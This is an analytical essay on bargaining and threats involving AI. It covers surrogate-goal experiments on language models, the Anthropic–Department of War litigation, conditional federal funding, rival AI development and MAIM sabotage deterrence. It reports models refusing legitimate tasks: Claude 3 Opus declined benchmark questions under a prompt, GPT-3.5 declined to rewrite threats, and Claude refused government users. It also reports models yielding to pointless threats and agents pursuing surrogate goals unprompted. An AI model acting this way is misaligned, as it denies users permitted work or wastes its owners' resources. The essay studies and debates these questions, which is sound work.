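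*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, by Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), reports preliminary tests in which some language models seemed inclined never to give in to threats. Others gave in even to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to harmful ones.

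Oesterheld and colleagues suspect that the models learned this from their training data. People rarely threaten to do something pointless. Someone who threatens to bake nine extremely salty loaves of bread unless they get $100 probably has some reason to think the other person cares about the bread. Whatever the cause, a developer would not want a negotiator to give up weight in an AI's objective because someone threatened to bake pizzas.

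### Surrogate goals

Oesterheld and colleagues wanted to make real threats less damaging. Suppose a rival tells a business owner's AI agent that it will spend $100 on negative advertisements unless the business leaves the local market. If the agent refuses and the rival goes ahead, the rival loses $100 and the business loses customers.

A *surrogate goal* is an extra goal that the owner gives the agent so that threats target something harmless. Here, the agent could care as much about stopping the rival from burning $100 as about stopping it from spending $100 on the advertisements. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead. This threat is just as likely to work and would cost the rival the same amount to carry out, but it would not harm the business.

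In the running example, sabotage lowers A's payoff by 0.1, so B could tell its agent to care as much about A destroying 0.1 of its own resources as about sabotage.

| | A threatens sabotage | A threatens to burn 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| B's agent gives in | A 0.80, B 0.20 | A 0.80, B 0.20 |
| B's agent refuses and A carries out the threat | A 0.30, B −0.30 | A 0.30, B 0.10 |

The surrogate goal saves B 0.4 if A carries out its threat. If the agent gives in, the goal makes no difference, so A keeps its whole threat advantage.

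This protection might lead B to refuse more often. If A would burn the resources despite a refusal with probability *p*, and would otherwise drop the threat and bargain, refusing would be worth 0.35 − 0.25*p* to B. That is more than the 0.20 from giving in as long as *p* is below 60 per cent, whereas with sabotage *p* would have to be below about 23 per cent. But if B's agent became less willing to give in to the harmless threat, A would have a reason to go back to threatening sabotage, and B would lose the protection.

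A must also believe that B's agent really cares about the burning. Even then, A has no reason to prefer the harmless threat if the agent responds to both in the same way. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat. This would encourage A to switch, but if A failed to notice the surrogate goal, B would have changed how its agent handles real threats without any benefit.

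B can use this method without working out how strong A's bargaining position is or whether A is likely to make a threat. If B instead paid A a fixed amount to leave it alone, B would have to estimate how much A could otherwise get. A surrogate goal also doesn't make A worse off, whereas a commitment never to give in might. Two developers who disagree completely about what each is entitled to could therefore still agree to use surrogate goals. This would make failed threats less destructive without requiring the developers to decide whether threats should affect the AI's objective.

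Surrogate goals work only for harm that the threatener doesn't want for its own sake. The fanatic who wants heretics punished would have no interest in burning money instead. A surrogate goal also wouldn't stop A from leaving to build its own AI, since A would rather have the AI than burn resources.

### Testing surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4, then selected and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys an advertisement in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company instead threatens to burn the money that spreading the rumours would have cost. Each scenario also has a version with a pointless threat.

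They tried four ways of giving a model the surrogate goal:

- A prompt explains surrogate goals and asks the model to adopt one.
- *Fine-tuning* trains the model further on examples, so that it responds to surrogate threats as it would to the original ones.
- A three-step method first asks the model whether a scenario contains a surrogate threat. If it does, the model rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and then responds to the rewritten version.
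- A variant of the three-step method uses a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

The three steps take place in separate conversations, so the context for the model's final response doesn't include the fact that the original threat was harmless. Including it might make the model less likely to give in.

The main measure was how closely a model's chance of giving in to a surrogate threat matched its earlier chance of giving in to the corresponding ordinary threat. The researchers estimated these chances by sampling 20 responses for each version of a scenario. They had already adjusted the basic instructions so that models gave in to some ordinary threats but not to pointless ones. Without this adjustment, a model that never gave in would have got a perfect score. The results therefore provide little evidence of how often a model would give in without the adjusted instructions.

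Fine-tuning gave the closest match, with the three-step method close behind. The simple prompt did much worse. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all several generations old by publication, and the researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite threats so often that the three-step method produced usable answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

A surrogate goal could cause trouble if an agent pursued it when nobody was making a threat. For example, an agent that hates burning money might waste its owner's resources campaigning against an art installation that involves burning banknotes. Oesterheld and colleagues checked for this with another 1,216 scenarios. The three-step method changed the models' behaviour by about 1 to 5 percentage points, and fine-tuning changed it by about 9. The simple prompt changed it by a little over 5 points when models could reason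 before answering, and by more than 10 when they couldn't.

The three-step method and fine-tuning had little or no effect on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus do much worse, apparently because the model refused more questions. Oesterheld and colleagues prefer the three-step method overall because it leaves behaviour almost unchanged when there is no surrogate threat.

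Their agents could only choose whether to give in. But B could also respond to a threat of sabotage by making backups, going to court or warning its other partners. It isn't obvious what the equivalent of a backup would be if A threatened to burn money. A third developer that relies on B's data would complicate matters further, because only sabotage would hurt it.

The experiment also tested only the agents that receive threats. No real opponent had to choose between threatening the owner and threatening to burn its own money, so we don't know whether threateners would trust a surrogate goal enough to switch to the second threat. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat.

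## Government retaliation: the Anthropic case and the law on official threats

In early 2026, the AI developer Anthropic and its customer, the US Department of Defense (which now calls itself the Department of War), bargained over the rules for using Anthropic's Claude models. Each accused the other of coercion. When the talks failed, the government carried out one of its two threats, and two federal courts, applying different laws, reached opposite results on it. The dispute was about terms of use, not what to train Claude to pursue. But like A and B, the parties disagreed about what one side may do to the other for refusing.

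### Two restrictions and an ultimatum

In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts, most of which were undisputed. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms let them use it for work such as offensive cyber operations and analysing foreign intelligence, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these terms and could not directly see how the Department of War was using Claude. With the restrictions in place, the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

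That autumn, the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

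On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei. Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a *supply chain risk*, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier on national security grounds. He would also bar it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with the department, or any other agency. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry for national defence, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

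It is hard to see how both threats could have reflected what the department would do if the talks failed. To compel supply, it would have had to treat Claude as essential to national security, but to designate Anthropic, it had to treat Claude as a danger to national security.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the department up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". The formal designation followed on March 3.

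### Who was strong-arming whom?

Trump accused Anthropic of "trying to STRONG-ARM the Department of War", and Hegseth wrote that it wanted "veto power" over military operations. Their complaint makes some sense, because a supplier can cause trouble by insisting on its terms when a customer already uses its product in daily work. A military has more reason than most customers to fear this.

But Anthropic was proposing to keep selling Claude on terms that the department had accepted for two years, or else to help it stop using Claude. Neither would leave the department worse off than in the usual course of events. The department would lose something by a refusal only if it had a right to unrestricted use of whatever it bought. Hegseth asserted such a right when he wrote that the department "must have full, unrestricted access". A buyer may make this a condition of buying, but that doesn't oblige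 a seller to agree.

Judge Lin thought "strong-arm" referred to public pressure, because the private emails were respectful and Anthropic had offered an orderly transition. Amodei had published an essay on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons in January and given an interview to the *New York Times* in February. Hale would have said both sides were using coercion, because each withheld something the other wanted. That may be true, but a court needs to know which kinds of pressure the law permits.

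### Judge Lin's ruling

On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all of its claims. She accepted that the department was "free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and her order allowed it to end its contracts lawfully. She objected to the broader measures, finding that the government had taken them to punish Anthropic for criticising it.

To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by showing that it would have done the same if Anthropic had kept quiet.

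Much of the evidence of motive came from the government. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance". Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating the contract, wrote the four-page memorandum that justified the designation. He gave several reasons why the risk had grown, including that Anthropic had insisted on its terms and had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

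The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin answered that the restrictions had been in force for two years without anyone calling them a security risk. She found no mention of such a risk in the record until the press had reported the dispute. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The department would have been unlikely to keep negotiating with Anthropic if it had really feared sabotage.

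The government's position also changed during the case. It first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude down mid-operation. Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it cannot access or alter a model once the department has deployed it. The government's lawyers then said they feared that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version, whatever its contract said. Lin noted that if this was the danger, accepting the department's terms would not have removed it.

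As with Berman's blackmailers, we can examine any threat presented as a precaution by asking whether the demand fits the stated reason for the threat. Hegseth's demand did not fit a fear of secret tampering, since a company that planned to tamper could have agreed to the demand and tampered anyway. Anthropic's open refusal is also weak evidence that it would secretly sabotage its customer, though the government could argue that the refusal showed the company was untrustworthy.

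Lin also distinguished the government's power as a customer from its power as a sovereign. Courts give the government more freedom to respond to the speech of its employees and contractors than to that of the general public, because it has work to get done. She held that this freedom applies when the government ends a contract or declines to award one, but that it did not apply when the government barred Anthropic permanently from all federal work, told other companies to stop trading with it, and made a public example of it. She added that the government would have lost even under the more lenient standard.

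The designation had other legal faults. The law the department relied on covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert its systems, and Lin read this as covering covert acts rather than open disagreement about a contract. The department gave Anthropic no notice or chance to respond beforehand. Its own regulations required an intelligence official to assess the risk, but Michael did the assessment instead, one business day after Hegseth had announced the designation.

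The government's lawyers did not defend the order that contractors stop all dealings with Anthropic, and they conceded that no statute authorised it. Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The department had also designated Anthropic under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review designations under that law. On September 25, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

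| | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, add unwanted functions maliciously, or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage, add unwanted functions maliciously, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Why the government acted | Anthropic criticised it in public | Anthropic refused a contract term |
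| Was notice after the event enough? | No, because nothing was urgent | Yes, because the department needed to act quickly |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation lawful |

Some of the disagreement comes from the wording of the two laws. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news report on the opinion, notes that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law.

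Under the broader one, the majority held that the department did not need to show any bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court. A company that trains its model to refuse certain tasks is manipulating it in this sense, even if its reasons are good.

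The D.C. Circuit pointed out that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad had also left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as it needed. Anthropic said it had no remote off switch. The judges replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour anew in every version, and that the department can't rely forever on versions "trapped in amber".

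These incidents look less alarming in Judge Lin's ruling. One involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the disputed military operation, and Amodei had told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection. But the majority only had to decide whether the department had enough support for thinking there was a risk, not whether Anthropic had done anything wrong, and it gave the department more deference because the question concerned national security.

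The law also requires the department to consider less intrusive measures. The majority accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of investigating every use of Claude by contractors. It thought any mistake in giving notice was harmless, because Anthropic later received the department's reasons, responded to them and failed to persuade the department.

The majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety but found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for its advocacy. The same three judges had already attributed the designation to that refusal in an April order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

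The two courts were partly looking at different speech. The majority asked whether the department had punished Anthropic for supporting more regulation of AI, while Lin asked whether it had punished Anthropic for publicly criticising the department during the talks. The second question is harder because a company's refusal and its explanation of the refusal come at the same time. Companies would have little protection when they explain themselves if the government could always say that it was responding only to the refusal. But if a public explanation shielded a company from the consequences of refusing, any supplier could protect its contract by publicly explaining why it refused. Lin addressed this by requiring the government to prove that it would have acted the same way without the criticism.

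### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Henderson thought the majority had misread the law. "Manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she took it to mean something similar. According to CCIA, she concluded that Congress was concerned with "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". A contractor that openly enforces terms the government dislikes does not fit that description.

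She also said that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". On this view, the ruling changes the disagreement point for every AI company that negotiates with the department. A company that refuses can expect to lose the contract and also be designated a threat.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier criticises the majority for basing key parts of its reading on a dictionary when Congress's own words suggest a narrower purpose (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, 2026). On November 20, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-executive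 rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

Until then, the exclusion from the department's supply chain stands. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, explained after the April order that defence contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere. Some may decide that keeping the two separate is too much trouble. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome suggest that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

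### The case for self-protection

The government can make a good argument for excluding Claude without accusing Anthropic of planning sabotage. A military must know in advance what its tools will do. Nobody can fully inspect a large AI model to find out what it will refuse, and tests can cover only some of the situations that arise in a war. If the developer also disagrees with the military about how to use the model, the next version might refuse more. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, from the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, argues that a supplier who can "withhold, alter, or condition access" creates a risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage.

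As an example, Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would need to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the restrictions. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but a commander would not want to depend on somebody answering the phone.

Contractors build Claude into software that they sell to the department, so to remove Claude from its systems, the department has to tell them not to use it there as well as end its own contract. And elected governments have a better claim than companies to decide how to fight wars. None of this requires the department to show that Anthropic did anything wrong, because we don't normally ask people to prove misconduct before they stop relying on someone.

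But Lin had good reason to doubt that fear of Claude explained everything the government did. The department and its cloud providers test each version of Claude before using it, and the department decides when to install a new one. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. After the designation, it discussed collaborating with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model, including for sensitive work.

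But even if we fully accept the argument for self-protection, it supports only some of the measures. It gives the department a reason to remove Claude from military systems, but not to stop a company that makes aircraft parts for the military from using Claude to answer letters from its other customers, or to stop agencies with no role in national security from using it at all.

### Declining to buy and punishing a refusal

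The sums involved show how much the broader measures added to the government's bargaining power. The 2025 agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years. Anthropic estimated that the measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" if all of them took effect, at least ten times as much. In Nash's formula, each extra dollar the department could make Anthropic lose, at no cost to itself, would gain the department 50 cents in the bargain.

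All four of the government's options would leave Anthropic worse off than before, so each counts as a threat if the baseline is what usually happens. The other tests give different results for different options.

| Option | Does Anthropic have a right to be free of it? | Would the department want it even if it couldn't change anyone's mind? | Could a reputation for refusing have prevented it? | Would it leave Anthropic worse off than if the department didn't exist? |
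|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the contract | No, if the department keeps to the contract | Yes | No | No |
| Exclude Claude from the department's systems | The courts disagree | Yes, if it distrusts Claude | No | Only through harm to its reputation |
| Bar contractors from unrelated dealings with Anthropic | Yes | No | Not if the aim was to warn others | Yes |
| Compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions | Depends on the Defense Production Act | Yes | No | Yes |

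The department may end the contract under all of these tests. It wants an AI it can use for all lawful purposes, so it has a reason to buy from someone else if Anthropic won't sell one, and Anthropic has no right to keep it as a customer.

Excluding Claude from the department's systems is similar, except for the label. A customer who changes suppliers doesn't usually declare the old one a danger to the nation. Before Lin suspended the measures in March, more than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers had contacted the company with fears and doubts about being associated with it. If the department could have removed Claude under its ordinary purchasing rules, as Lin believed, the label mostly did extra harm. The majority in Washington, however, accepted that the department needed the broader power.

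The ban on unrelated dealings is the closest parallel to A's threat of sabotage. The ban would have harmed Anthropic's business with third parties and lost the department some goodwill or efficiency among its own contractors. It would not have made military systems safer, so it fails the purpose test. Gauthier's proviso also excludes it, because without the department Anthropic could have sold to these companies freely.

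The refusal test gives a more awkward result, because it counts the demand as trade when one company faces it alone. A firm reputation for refusing would have made the ban pointless if its only purpose had been to change Anthropic's mind. But Lin found that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, so, as with the lone taxpayer, it had a reason to go ahead anyway. AI companies might do better by refusing together, but each can gain a contract by agreeing to what another has refused. According to a news report in the court record, OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic.

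Neither the purpose test nor the refusal test rules out compulsion. The department would want unrestricted use of Claude for its own sake, and it could take that use without an agreement, as A could take B's data. To object to compulsion, we need a claim about what Anthropic has a right to withhold.

Özden (2026) argues in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* that, in addition to claiming retaliation, Anthropic could have relied on *303 Creative v. Elenis*. In that case, the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not force a web designer to create websites expressing messages she disagreed with. This argument would be most useful against an order to retrain Claude, but it is less clear that it would help against an order to delete two clauses from a contract. The courts did not need to decide what the Defense Production Act allows, because the government never used it against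 Anthropic.

The order of events also matters, because once the measures were in place, any new contract the department offered would have come with relief from them. Zimmerman would call such an offer coercive, because the department itself was keeping Anthropic from the better position it had been in before. Michael's March 4 email fits this description, despite its friendly tone.

### The general rule on official threats

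The Supreme Court's main recent decision on official threats is *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo headed New York's insurance regulator. According to the NRA, a gun-rights group, she told executives of the insurance market Lloyd's in 2018 that she would go easier on its violations of insurance law if it stopped doing business with gun groups. All nine justices agreed that, if the NRA's account was true, she had violated the First Amendment.

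An official may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but she may not use her power over those people to punish or suppress the group's speech. To distinguish persuasion from coercion, courts consider her tone, whether she has authority over the people she is addressing, whether they took her words as a threat, and whether she mentioned consequences for refusing.

Vullo had the right to enforce insurance law and Lloyd's had no right to leniency, so a simple moralized baseline would treat her proposal as an offer. The justices' objection resembles the usual one to blackmail. She was allowed to prosecute and to express her opinion of the NRA, but she could not offer leniency in exchange for Lloyd's cutting off a gun group, because doing so does nothing to correct a violation of insurance law. Similarly, a regulator who has found a real safety problem at an AI developer may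 demand that the developer fix it, but not that it stop criticising the government.

Judge Lin cited *Vullo* against the government's claim that contract negotiations involve no protected speech. In that case, the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument that officials who target a group's business relationships are not targeting its speech. Hegseth also put pressure on third parties, openly ordering contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic.

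However, the rule protects speech but doesn't give a supplier a general right to refuse the government's terms without consequences. If Anthropic had rejected the contract silently, *Vullo* would have helped it little, and it would have had to rely on the limits in the procurement laws. The D.C. Circuit's broad reading of one of those laws therefore matters a great deal to companies that would rather not argue in public.

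### Money with conditions attached

When the federal government bargains with states, it more often threatens to withhold money. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Supreme Court considered a law that expanded Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The federal government would pay nearly all the cost of covering the new patients. But a state that refused to cover them could lose all its Medicaid funding, including the money for patients it already covered. Seven of the nine justices held that this threat was unconstitutional.

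Chief Justice John Roberts called the threat "a gun to the head". Federal Medicaid money made up more than 10 per cent of a typical state's budget, so states had no real choice. He contrasted the threat with a condition the Court had upheld in 1987, under which Congress withheld 5 per cent of highway funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. South Dakota stood to lose less than half of 1 per cent of its budget in that case.

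The remedy followed the distinction between offers and threats. The government could still withhold the new money from states that refused the expansion, since this left them where they were, but it could not take away the old money. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg objected that Congress could have abolished Medicaid and replaced it with a larger programme, so the states had no right to the old money either. Like Nozick's addict, the states had good reason to count on a supply they perhaps had no right to, and Roberts gave weight to that expectation.

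In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that used conditional funding against state AI laws. It told the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws it considered onerous and, as far as federal law allowed, to deny the states that had them part of the money from a $42.45 billion broadband programme Congress had created in 2021. The part at stake was the money left over after the cost of building networks. The order also told agencies to consider whether they could make other grants depend on states either not passing such laws or agreeing not to enforce them.

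Under the standard in *NFIB*, a state would struggle to show that losing the leftover broadband money was coercive. Even the whole programme is small compared with what the states spend in a year, and it pays for a temporary project, whereas Medicaid pays for ongoing medical treatment. A state that wanted to keep its AI law could probably afford to lose the money. The argument for coercion would be stronger if agencies applied the same condition to many grants, because a state might be able to give up any one of them but not all.

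States have better objections that don't depend on the amount of pressure. Since the 1987 case, the Court has said that a condition should relate to the purpose of the money, and rules on how companies build or use AI have little to do with laying cables to rural homes. A second objection is that the power to attach conditions belongs to Congress, so a president who adds one needs to show that Congress authorised it. Congress created the broadband programme without making the money depend on a state's AI laws. The contractor ban had a similar defect. No statute allowed it, so the government had to give up defending it, and no court had to decide how much pressure the ban put on Anthropic.

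## Building a rival AI as a walk-away option

Anthropic could refuse the Department of War's terms because it had its own AI and other customers for it. A developer in a shared project has the same freedom to refuse only if it could build an AI without its partner. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) point out that people will compare any shared AI with one they could build without their partners.

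Better design can make sharing an AI more attractive than building a rival. Suppose Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. If Alice could get 22 by buying her own robot, she would reject the equal split but accept the division by colour.

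But once the robot sees the cake, one of them gets nothing. Critch and Russell note that such a contract helps only if the owners are willing to uphold it after it has settled their bets. A developer that forecast poorly would end up with less weight in the shared AI and might then threaten to leave.

Leaving to build its own AI seems a legitimate option for A because A could do so even if it had never met B. But Critch and Russell warn that "everyone loses" in a rushed arms race, so A's departure can hurt B even if A never interferes with B's project.

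Staying out of the race may not protect B either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares an AI race with a nuclear standoff, in which a country is tempted to strike first only if the prize is larger than

(I + (1 − π) × D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the cost of trying. If D is 100 and I is 1, the prize has to be worth 102 when π is 50 per cent and 910 when it is 10 per cent. The ability to retaliate therefore protects a country that waits. In an AI race, the follower may have no way to retaliate. If the leader succeeds, it dominates the follower, and if it loses control of its AI, the follower suffers the full disaster too.

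### Should B's loss from the race count?

In the running example, A's own AI is worth 0.4 to A, and B gets 0.1 by working alone. Suppose that A's AI would also lower B's fallback to −0.1, although A doesn't want to hurt B. Half of B's loss comes from customers who switch to A. The other half comes from danger, because B would have to rush its own testing and A's system might cause an accident.

| Treatment of B's loss | dA | dB | A's share | B's share |
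|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it counts | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Only the lost customers count | 0.4 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| None of it counts | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| A would have to compensate B in full | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The 0.75 passes both the purpose test and the refusal test, because A wants its own AI anyway and would build it even if B were known to refuse. The first row also describes what B would actually face if the talks failed.

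The first row is a seriously flawed rule for a mediator because it rewards A for making its project more dangerous to B. On most people's view of what competitors owe each other, B has no right to keep its customers, and could have tried to win A's, but it has a much better claim not to be exposed to A's accidents. A mediator who accepts both points would choose the second row. Gauthier's proviso supports the last row if lost customers are a cost that A imposes.

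The formula also leaves out much of what makes a race dangerous. If the race lowered A's fallback as much as B's, the split would stay the same because the difference between their fallbacks wouldn't change. The formula leaves out danger to bystanders entirely, since they have no fallback in a bargain between A and B. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to analyze when pausing would be in states' own interest, assuming that they care mainly about their survival, prosperity and position. Enough shared danger could make racing a poor fallback even for a selfish state, but such a state would have no reason to stop if the danger fell only on other people.

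### Building, bluffing and blocking

Building a rival AI is easiest to defend when the developer prefers its own system. It is then permissible under all the usual tests, provided that it doesn't expose others to dangers they have a right to avoid.

But A might announce a rival AI that it would rather not build. Suppose the AI is so expensive that building it would leave A with only 0.05, while selling its chips and leaving the field would give A 0.15. If B expects A to sell, the fallbacks are 0.15 for A and 0.1 for B, and A's share of the shared AI is 0.525. If B expects A to build, the fallbacks are 0.05 and −0.1, and A's share rises to 0.575. The threat works like sabotage, because carrying it out would lose A 0.10 and B 0.20. If A knew that B would never concede anything to avoid a rival, A would sell its chips. The announcement therefore fails the purpose test and counts as extortion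 under the refusal test. A simple rights-based test still allows it if A has a right to build.

Knowingly building a less safe AI has the opposite pattern. Suppose A skips some safety tests, which raises its own fallback from 0.40 to 0.44 and lowers B's from −0.1 to −0.3. If both changes count, A's share rises from 0.75 to 0.87, and 0.10 of that gain comes from B's loss. A passes the purpose test because it wants to finish sooner for its own sake, and it would skip the tests even if B refused to bargain. Excluding this fallback therefore requires a view about which risks A may impose on B.

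A developer could also keep others from building and then offer them a share, which is a coercive offer by Zimmerman's condition. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that the United States seek coordination with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls", and argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first. China would presumably prefer to negotiate with free access to chips, so offering it a small say in a joint AI while the controls lasted would meet Zimmerman's condition. Amodei proposes cooperation on safety rather than a say in a joint AI. In either case, whether the controls may legitimately affect the terms depends on whether they are justified.

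| A's conduct | Does it leave others with less than they are owed? | Would A want to do it anyway? | Would a reputation for refusing prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds the AI it prefers | Only if it is too dangerous | Yes | No |
| Announces a rival only to win concessions | No, if A has a right to build | No | Yes |
| Builds a knowingly less safe AI | Yes, if others have a right to avoid the extra risk | Yes | No |
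| Blocks others, then offers a share | Yes, if A had no right to block them | Yes, if it blocks them for security | Only if it blocks them for leverage |
| Threatens to sabotage a rival | Yes, unless the rival has no right to build | Only if the rival threatens A | Not if the rival threatens A |

### Sabotage as deterrence

The last row describes a real proposal, *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM). *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) introduced it as a way for states to keep each other from racing to superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks). The only state with superintelligence might be able to dominate all the others, so states would sabotage any rival project that came close to building it. If every state expected this, none would have much reason to try. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists the means as covert sabotage,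 open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression", because the state seeking total dominance is the one coercing others. They disagree about the baseline for judging coercion. Sabotage leaves a state worse off than if its rivals had let it build the AI, but it may still leave the state with everything it has a right to.

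Suppose B could build a superintelligence worth 0.6 to B and −0.4 to A. A could sabotage the project, leaving A at −0.1 and B at −0.2.

| If the talks fail | dA | dB | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B builds superintelligence alone | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Neither builds alone | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A sabotages B's project | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

A would rather carry out this sabotage than let B succeed, so a reputation for refusing to give in wouldn't protect B. In the original example, A lost 0.1 by sabotaging a project that did it no harm. Most of A's gain here is protection. Removing B's bid for dominance from the disagreement point raises A's share from 0 to 0.50, and only the last 0.05 comes from damage to B. A mediator who thinks that neither side may build superintelligence alone can use the second row, which credits neither B's bid nor A's sabotage.

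What A demands also matters. If A asks B to stop or to allow inspections, meeting the demand removes A's reason to attack. If A asks for most of the weight in a shared AI, it is using a defensive weapon to get something other than defense.

Much of the criticism of MAIM is about whether it would work. Rehman and colleagues argue that a state that halts its project ends up about as badly off as one that loses it to sabotage, so the threat of sabotage may not deter states. In the example, B gets 0 by halting, −0.2 if A's sabotage succeeds and 0.6 if it fails. B should go ahead if it thinks the sabotage has more than a 25 per cent chance of failing. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a determined state would have to spend heavily on protection, and that threats tied to the riskiest methods could steer it towards safer ones.

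David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected that rivals might not have time to act. Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement, and Abecassis thinks this could take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections range from months to years. Jason Ross Arnold worried that states can't see each other's progress well enough to avoid surprises. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this danger but attribute it to the race itself, and they propose inspections and agreed steps of escalation to reduce it.

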